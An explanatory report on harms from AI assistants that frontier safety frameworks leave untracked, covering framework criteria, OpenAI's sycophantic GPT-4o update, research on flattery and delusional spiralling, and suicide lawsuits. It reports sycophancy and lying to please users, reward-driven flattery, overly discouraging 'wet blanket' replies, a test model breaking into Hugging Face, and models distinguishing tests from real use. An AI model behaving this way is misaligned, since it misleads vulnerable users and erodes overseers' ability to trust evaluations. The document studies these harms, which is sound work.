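# Harms from AI Assistants That Safety Frameworks Did Not Track

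## How safety frameworks decide which harms to track

An AI assistant is a product that converses with people or carries out tasks for them. It is built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) are the best known. Their developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that name a few catastrophic hazards, such as help with biological weapons, and commit the company to act when a model becomes able to contribute to one of them. Since 2025, lawsuits, press reports and developers' own disclosures have linked widely used assistants to other harms, including suicides, emotional dependence, flattery that fed delusions, hateful and sexualised output, coding agents that cheat at their tasks, and ordinary crime. None of these harms triggered a framework's commitments, partly because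 of how developers choose which hazards to list, and partly because they can change much about an assistant without changing what it is able to do.

### What shapes an assistant's behaviour

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which gives the model most of its knowledge and skill. The developer then trains the model with a reward signal, a score used to make highly rated responses more likely. The score may come from people who compare two answers, the thumbs-up button in the product, a second model that imitates human ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. This training reinforces whatever behavior earned a high score, whether or not the developer wanted it.

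Developers can change two further layers, the system prompt and the content policy, without retraining the model. The system prompt is a set of instructions about tone, tools and subjects to avoid that the developer places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A developer can rewrite it in minutes. The content policy is the developer's set of rules on what the assistant may say or produce. The developer enforces it through training, the system prompt and separate filtering programs called classifiers.

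An assistant's manner can change sharply while its abilities stay the same, so researchers separate capability, or what a model can do under the best conditions, from propensity, or how often it behaves a certain way in use. A model that can write a flattering letter on request may have the same capability as one that flatters everyone who talks to it, but their propensities are very different.

### The if-then logic

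The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the general form of a safety framework, in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular mitigations at each one, and is prepared to pause development or release if those mitigations are not in place. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies, and Anthropic adopted one in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' policies now share, including conditions for halting development and tests designed not to underestimate what a model can do.

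OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) links a named hazard, biological weapons, to required safeguards. A model reaches the High capability threshold if it gives a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021. To check this, OpenAI tests how well the model supplies sensitive information at five stages of weapon-making, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and whether it can use outside tools, for example to order materials online. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it and must tighten security during development. A higher threshold, Critical, applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could complete the whole engineering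 cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. At that threshold, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

When a model is found to have reached a threshold, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

These tests are meant to find the upper limit of a model's ability. OpenAI runs them at the model's highest settings with the best supporting software. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get past refusals. The tests are not meant to measure how the released product treats people in everyday use.

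In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. After gathering more evidence, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level, and its *Path to Astra* describes delays to parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI began to act before it had settled the question, in line with its framework, under which work on safeguards starts once a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

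### How OpenAI chooses its tracked categories

A tracked category is a hazard that a safety framework names and requires models to be tested for. OpenAI's current rules for choosing these categories come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The rules first require that a risk be severe, meaning that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In a footnote, OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the gravest risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many less severe risks.

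A capability becomes a tracked category if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI based in part on a framework published by Meta:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: the company can build or adopt capability tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible account of how the harm would reach the floor.
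- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor by using existing tools (those of about 2021, for instance) and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The net new criterion rests on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. The criterion also makes the list of tracked harms forward-looking. OpenAI notes that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but that a new kind of severe harm may call for safeguards before anyone has suffered it.

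Three categories qualified for tracking in 2025: biological and chemical capability (described above), cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks from only a high-level goal. In AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*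 (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new text, described all three as established areas with mature tests and safeguards already under way.

Below them sits a list of research categories, which could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. Here OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long chain of actions without human direction;
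- sandbagging, or underperforming on safety tests;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological threats.

For sandbagging and undermining safeguards, OpenAI's definitions cover a model's propensity as well as its ability. Propensity also matters after a trigger, when OpenAI has to show that a highly capable model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative. OpenAI may argue that the model reliably follows instructions, and it lists "lying to the user to appease them" as an example of evidence against that claim. The document therefore treats eagerness to please as evidence about whether a dangerous model is under control.

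### Which releases the rules cover

The Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not addressed in an earlier safeguards report. OpenAI's examples are every frontier model it plans to release externally, any agentic system (one that takes actions on a user's behalf) that substantially extends what such systems can do, and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model). The framework also covers incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

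A footnote covers models that developers derive from older ones by distilling them (training a smaller model to imitate the original), fine-tuning them (training them further on selected examples) or quantising them (storing their numbers less precisely so that they cost less to run). If the original did not cross a High threshold, the derived model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. Because the test is an increase in capability, further training that changes only how an assistant talks to people would not ordinarily count as a new event, and neither would a new system prompt.

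### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI once tracked persuasion, a harm that can occur in conversation. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, covered cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. The company graded persuasion by the quality of human persuasion that a model could produce at almost no cost. Low meant content about as persuasive as a poor article, and medium meant typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. High meant a "country-wide change agent" who could dramatically affect elections. Critical meant that a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

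Under the framework's rules, OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below after mitigation, and the document's first worked example follows a model with a high persuasion score through the whole procedure. One sample test, which OpenAI offered only as an illustration, compared how much people's political beliefs shifted after a long series of one-to-one conversations with a digital "friend" that was either a model or a real human. The framework also defined the harm it covered more loosely than the later version does. Both set the same scale of economic damage, but the earlier one included severe harm or death for "many individuals", where the later one requires thousands.

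Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion as a tracked category. OpenAI wrote that it would continue to study "the persuasive and relational capabilities of models", including their effects on emotional wellbeing, and to investigate misuse of its products. It would do so as part of its wider safety work, because "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI did not go through the five criteria one by one, but pointed to its definition of severe harm and argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions at the level of society. The remaining measures were outside the framework: the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and work against covert influence operations.

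The 2023 document also had a workstream for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and assigned its Preparedness team to watch for new kinds of catastrophic risk and make the case for adding them. Version 2 has no workstream of that name. In it, OpenAI promises to review the tracked categories periodically, or when it learns significant new information, and the research categories serve as a list of candidates for tracking.

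### The lists now in force

In May 2026, harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's published documents in a second text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company issued to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new document counts harmful manipulation as one of four categories. Its severity floor is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's and includes contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

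OpenAI's manipulation category is less developed than some of its others so far. The company defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. It describes three tiers of capability each for cyber attack, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it.

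In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google DeepMind went further and set a capability threshold, which it calls a "critical capability level", for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse its manipulative powers to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes settings over the course of interactions with the model, resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind must review the case for safety before the external launch of a model that reaches a critical capability level. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to catch less extreme risks earlier.

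Anthropic has no comparable threshold. The capability table in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers weapons, misaligned AI systems (ones whose aims depart from their developers') in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Manipulation appears there only as something developers should show their models are not inclined to do. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Unusually, one of its thresholds depends on how AI systems are used as well as what they can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets.

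| Document | Current version | Tracked categories | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
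| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or destabilised global systems |
| Flynn and colleagues, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Include harmful manipulation, AI research and development, and misalignment | Severe harm |

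OpenAI's main list may change again. On 18 August 2026 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company no longer thought the Preparedness Framework fitted the systems it was building. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and the Astra finding followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to both events, including a two-week pause in some training and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The planned revision would combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release, but OpenAI announced no new tracked category with it. By early December 2026 the company had not published the revised framework, so the April 2025 version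 still applied.

### Safety work outside the frameworks

Developers may still address hazards that these lists leave out. Anthropic states that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and it leaves others to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. For example, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, in which requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers, both dated 30 October 2026. Google DeepMind also applies safety measures to its models before they reach any threshold.

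Tracking a harm affects what a bad result obliges a company to do. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has publicly promised not to release a model that crosses the High threshold for biological weapons until safeguards are in place. The framework includes no such promise for poor results on flattery, emotional dependence or the handling of a suicidal user. Whether those results delay a release depends on the company's other rules and on the judgement of the people running the launch.

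## Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI faced a launch decision of this kind over an update to GPT-4o, a model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it pleased or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. It first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then a much longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Together they describe the training that caused the problem and the review process that allowed the update to launch.

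### How training on approval produces sycophancy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training on approval, the reward comes from a preference model trained to predict the choices of human raters. If raters even slightly favour answers that agree with them, the preference model learns this bias, and the assistant's training can amplify it.

Researchers had measured sycophancy in language models before 2025. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) compared the language model PaLM-8B with a version trained further to follow instructions. The second version repeated the user's opinion 26% more often, and larger models did so more than smaller ones. The models could spot a plainly false sum when the user gave no opinion about it, so ignorance does not explain why they repeated users' opinions.

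*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on everyday tasks. The assistants praised an argument or poem more if the user said they liked it or had written it. They often backed down from a correct answer when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce accuracy by up to 27%. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants frequently repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

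To find out why AI assistants are sycophantic, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

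A small example shows how much the weight a developer gives each reward signal can matter. Suppose a user announces a plan to quit a job and sell an untested product. One response praises the plan and another questions it. The developer scores each response by adding a main reward signal to a thumbs-up signal multiplied by a weight. The thumbs-up signal estimates how likely users are to click the approval button. All the numbers in this example are invented.

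| Response | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total at weight 0.2 | Total at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| Questions the plan | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.20 |

The questioning response has the higher total at a weight of 0.2, but the two responses tie at 0.6, with totals of 1.04, and the praise is ahead at a weight of 1. As the weight rises, the main signal still scores the questioning response higher by the same margin, but it makes up a smaller share of the total.

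*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how far the assistant then moves under training that maximises reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β × reward), where β is how hard the developer trains, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the model gave each of the two responses above half the time before this training, then with β at 5 it would afterwards praise the plan 27% of the time under the lower thumbs-up weight and 73% under the higher one.

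Shapira and colleagues proved that sycophancy rises exactly when, among the responses the untrained model already gives, agreement with a false belief goes along with higher values of that multiplier. Under light training, this reduces to whether agreeing responses earn more reward on average than correcting ones. The same training adds little sycophancy to a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs to begin with. If the untrained model had praised the plan only 1% of the time, training would raise that to less than 3%. Shapira and colleagues also derived a penalty for agreement that the developer subtracts from the reward, chosen to stop sycophancy rising while changing the trained model as little as possible.

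Human raters may contribute less to sycophancy than early work suggested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguished warranted agreement with a user's claim from unwarranted agreement. In three sets of human preference data, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest when the user was right. However, when users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, they favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points. The corresponding margin was slightly negative in a dataset that recruited annotators from five countries to study diverse values. Of the three sources, Chatbot Arena most resembles the thumbs-up button, since in both cases ordinary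 users judge answers to their own questions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also studied automated judges, which many developers now use in place of some human raters. They asked a model to write scoring rules for attractive values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on rules that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, against 36.9% for rules that emphasised the opposite. The result shows that sycophancy can arise this way, but not how often it does, because the researchers picked 20 values they expected to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

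Some months before the GPT-4o update, there was already evidence that training directly on user reactions could be risky. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reported that models trained on simulated user feedback developed harmful, targeted behaviour. The researchers wrote that they did not advocate training on user feedback and hoped their results would count as evidence against it.

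### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT five times since May 2024, mostly to adjust its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one model. The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (details that ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI said each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy once they were combined.

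One change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered it useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

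The earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. The two explanations are consistent, but neither post gives the weights of the signals or describes a test in which OpenAI removed one change at a time. The longer post calls its diagnosis an "early assessment". The worked example above therefore shows the kind of mechanism OpenAI described, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up signal.

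OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff spent two days watching early use and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they expected. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

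### What the launch review measured

The update had gone through several stages of review. The first was offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The April model's results generally looked good.

Experienced staff then talked to the model at length, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly raised it during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

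Failing the safety evaluations would have blocked the release. They dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health, but it used its tests of the model's own misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to block launches. For models that might be at the frontier, the evaluations include the Preparedness Framework's checks, which would not detect a more flattering manner.

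Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. The users seemed to like the new model. The test was poorly suited to catching the problem, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and users' choices between two answers. The new reward signal had trained the model on the same kind of clicks, so the test partly measured what the model had already been trained to achieve.

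No stage of the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but the company's ongoing research on related problems such as emotional reliance was not yet part of that process. Managers therefore had good scores and satisfied users, while a few colleagues felt uneasy but could not point to a failed test. They launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the human testers.

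OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would formally treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.
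- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

OpenAI also said it would change how it used feedback, to favour long-term satisfaction, and would let users choose among several default personalities. By October 2025 it had built some of the missing tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new evaluation sets for emotional reliance and mental health, and compares the default model of August 2025 with an update launched on 3 October.

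OpenAI acknowledged in the May post that its review of general behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its review of the safety risks it already tracked. It also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier.

### What affirmation does to people's judgement

The most careful research on sycophancy's effects has focused on advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the gap ranged from 38 points for the least affirming model to 55 for the most.

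The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was wrong. They chose only posts whose author the readers had judged to be wrong. The models sided with the author in 51% of them. Given 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, including forgery and lying, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users "49% more often" than people do, is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. The rates also cover only responses that gave an explicit verdict, and the typical model gave one for only about 885 of the 3,027 advice questions.

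Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that Reddit readers had judged against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant for eight rounds. Participants whose behaviour was endorsed rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined cases and 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been endorsed.

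Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to these judgements. Nor did it matter whether the researchers attributed the reply to a person or an AI, although participants trusted replies attributed to an AI less. Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. A company that optimises for ratings and return visits would therefore have a reason to keep the behaviour that distorts its users' judgement.

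Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. This makes the size of the harm hard to judge, since the difference between the two conditions could come from endorsement making people more stubborn, criticism making them more reflective, or both.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, did include a neutral assistant, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic assistant did not lead them to blame the other person more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so this doesn't overturn the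 earlier result. But I expect a fair part of the gap in the earlier experiments came from the benefit of criticism, which users lose when an assistant only agrees.

The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest used no assistant. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for those with the neutral assistant. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. These effects are small, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. The effects appeared even though the assistant kept no memory between conversations.

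### How a rational user can be misled

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether only careless or vulnerable people could be drawn into delusions by a chatbot's flattery, as reports of such cases might suggest. Their paper, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, uses a mathematical model of a user who revises every belief exactly as the rules of probability require.

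The user starts out 50% confident in a claim, for example that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The assistant sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and otherwise points away from it. An impartial assistant reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, making up evidence if necessary. The parameter π is the share of rounds in which the assistant is sycophantic.

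A user who believes the assistant is impartial should multiply her odds on one side by 1.5 each time she hears a piece of evidence for it. Twelve more reports for the false side than for the true one then make her over 99% sure of something false. Chandra and colleagues counted this as a catastrophic spiral and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial assistant, significantly more common at π = 0.1, and happened in half of all conversations at π = 1. A feedback loop drives the result, because each report strengthens the belief that determines the next opinion she voices. An assistant that invented evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, caused fewer spirals.

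The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was to stop the assistant from saying anything false. This reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the assistant could still choose which truths to report. When the user voices the false view, an impartial assistant gives her evidence for it in 40% of rounds. A sycophantic but truthful assistant can do so in 64% of rounds, because it has two pieces of evidence to choose from and needs only one that supports the false view.

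The second remedy was to warn the user, who then estimated during the conversation how sycophantic the assistant was. Spirals became much rarer, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still more common than with an impartial assistant. Above 0.5, the flattery was so constant that the user noticed it and stopped trusting the assistant. With both remedies in place, a truthful sycophant misled the warned user more often than a lying one did, probably because selective truths leave fewer statistical traces.

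The simulation shows that a user can spiral without reasoning badly, but it does not measure how often real people spiral. Its numbers are arbitrary, though the researchers found that the overall pattern did not depend on them. More importantly, the simulated user gets all her evidence from the assistant, while a real person can ask a friend or read a newspaper. People who withdraw from others lose that protection.

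### Sycophancy in 2026 models

By 2026, sycophancy varied widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages, each containing a claim they had already assessed for validity. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time when the user seemed open to it.

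The team also tested the effect of memory like ChatGPT's by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. This supports OpenAI's suspicion in 2025 that memory can worsen sycophancy, although the profiles were synthetic and real memories are patchier.

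In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had increased slightly. Anthropic also found that the model could largely tell tests from real use. Although it had seen only modest effects on behaviour, this ability is a reason to check test scores against real conversations.

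### When agreement is welcome

Some agreement is harmless, and many people want it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants talk to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to cite objective advice. OpenAI's plan to offer a choice of personalities would satisfy more users, but on this evidence many of them would choose a sycophantic one.

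*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found the flattery merely irritating. Others, who were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, deliberately sought affirmation and said it helped. The researchers argue against eliminating sycophancy. In a companion paper on the same data, *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) describe users who believed that the assistant had reinforced a friend's delusions or made the users themselves dependent on it. Because people who post on a forum about ChatGPT are a self-selected group, neither paper can show which experience is more common.

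The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a model can comfort people without endorsing their beliefs. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' wellbeing, attributes the confusion between the two to preference labels that reward affirmation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built the distinction into their test, which does not count acknowledging a personal experience as a failure.

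Warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate in training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports on models trained to be warmer, using instructions that called for more empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings but no change to any fact. These models still made more errors and agreed more readily with their users.

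## Self-harm, delusion and dangerous advice

An assistant's habit of agreeing is more dangerous when the user is suicidal, delusional or deciding about medical treatment. By October 2026, users and bereaved families had filed more than 20 lawsuits against OpenAI over conversations of this kind. Others had sued Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Most of what the public knows about these conversations comes from the complaints, which give only the plaintiffs' account. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death at issue in the best-known case, but it has confirmed some of the technical weaknesses that plaintiffs describe.

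### How a conversation goes wrong

Some of these conversations began with ordinary requests. Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, started using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix problems with computers and gaming consoles. She died by suicide in 2025, aged 24, and her mother sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), the complaint says she first asked about suicidal thoughts in 2024. At first ChatGPT told her to contact a crisis line or emergency services. The complaint says she confided in it more as OpenAI made it sound more human, and that she disclosed suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times. It alleges that OpenAI's safety systems never ended a conversation or sent one to a human reviewer.

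OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, the day the first family sued over a suicide. The post said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly recommends a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but much later in a long conversation it gives an answer that breaks its own rules.

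The post does not give a cause, but the way language models work suggests one. A model computes each reply from the conversation so far. In a short exchange, a message about suicide makes up much of that text, and the situation resembles the examples developers use to train safe responses. After several hundred messages, the same message is a small part of a long exchange in which the assistant has already settled into a tone and let many dark remarks pass, so it may be most likely to continue in the same way.

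As a second layer of protection, ChatGPT had classifiers that blocked replies that broke the rules. OpenAI admitted that these sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less serious than it was. Such filters have particular trouble with risk that builds up slowly, and *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) reviews research in which this risk escaped checks that looked for keywords or judged one response at a time.

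In May 2026 OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that new safeguards had improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The earlier system therefore responded safely in at most two-thirds of those tests if the increase was relative, or at most half if it was 50 percentage points. Yet in October 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) had estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a different set of long conversations. OpenAI deliberately made both sets difficult, so neither figure describes ordinary use, but reliability scores evidently depend heavily on which conversations the developer chooses to test.

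Memory can carry a theme from one conversation to the next. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, first used ChatGPT for questions about weightlifting and nutrition. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026) reports that, according to his complaint, he told ChatGPT his diagnosis and medication, and it used the information to draw him further in during a manic episode. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and at times posed as God. He survived a suicide attempt, and ChatGPT allegedly returned to the subject a few days later.

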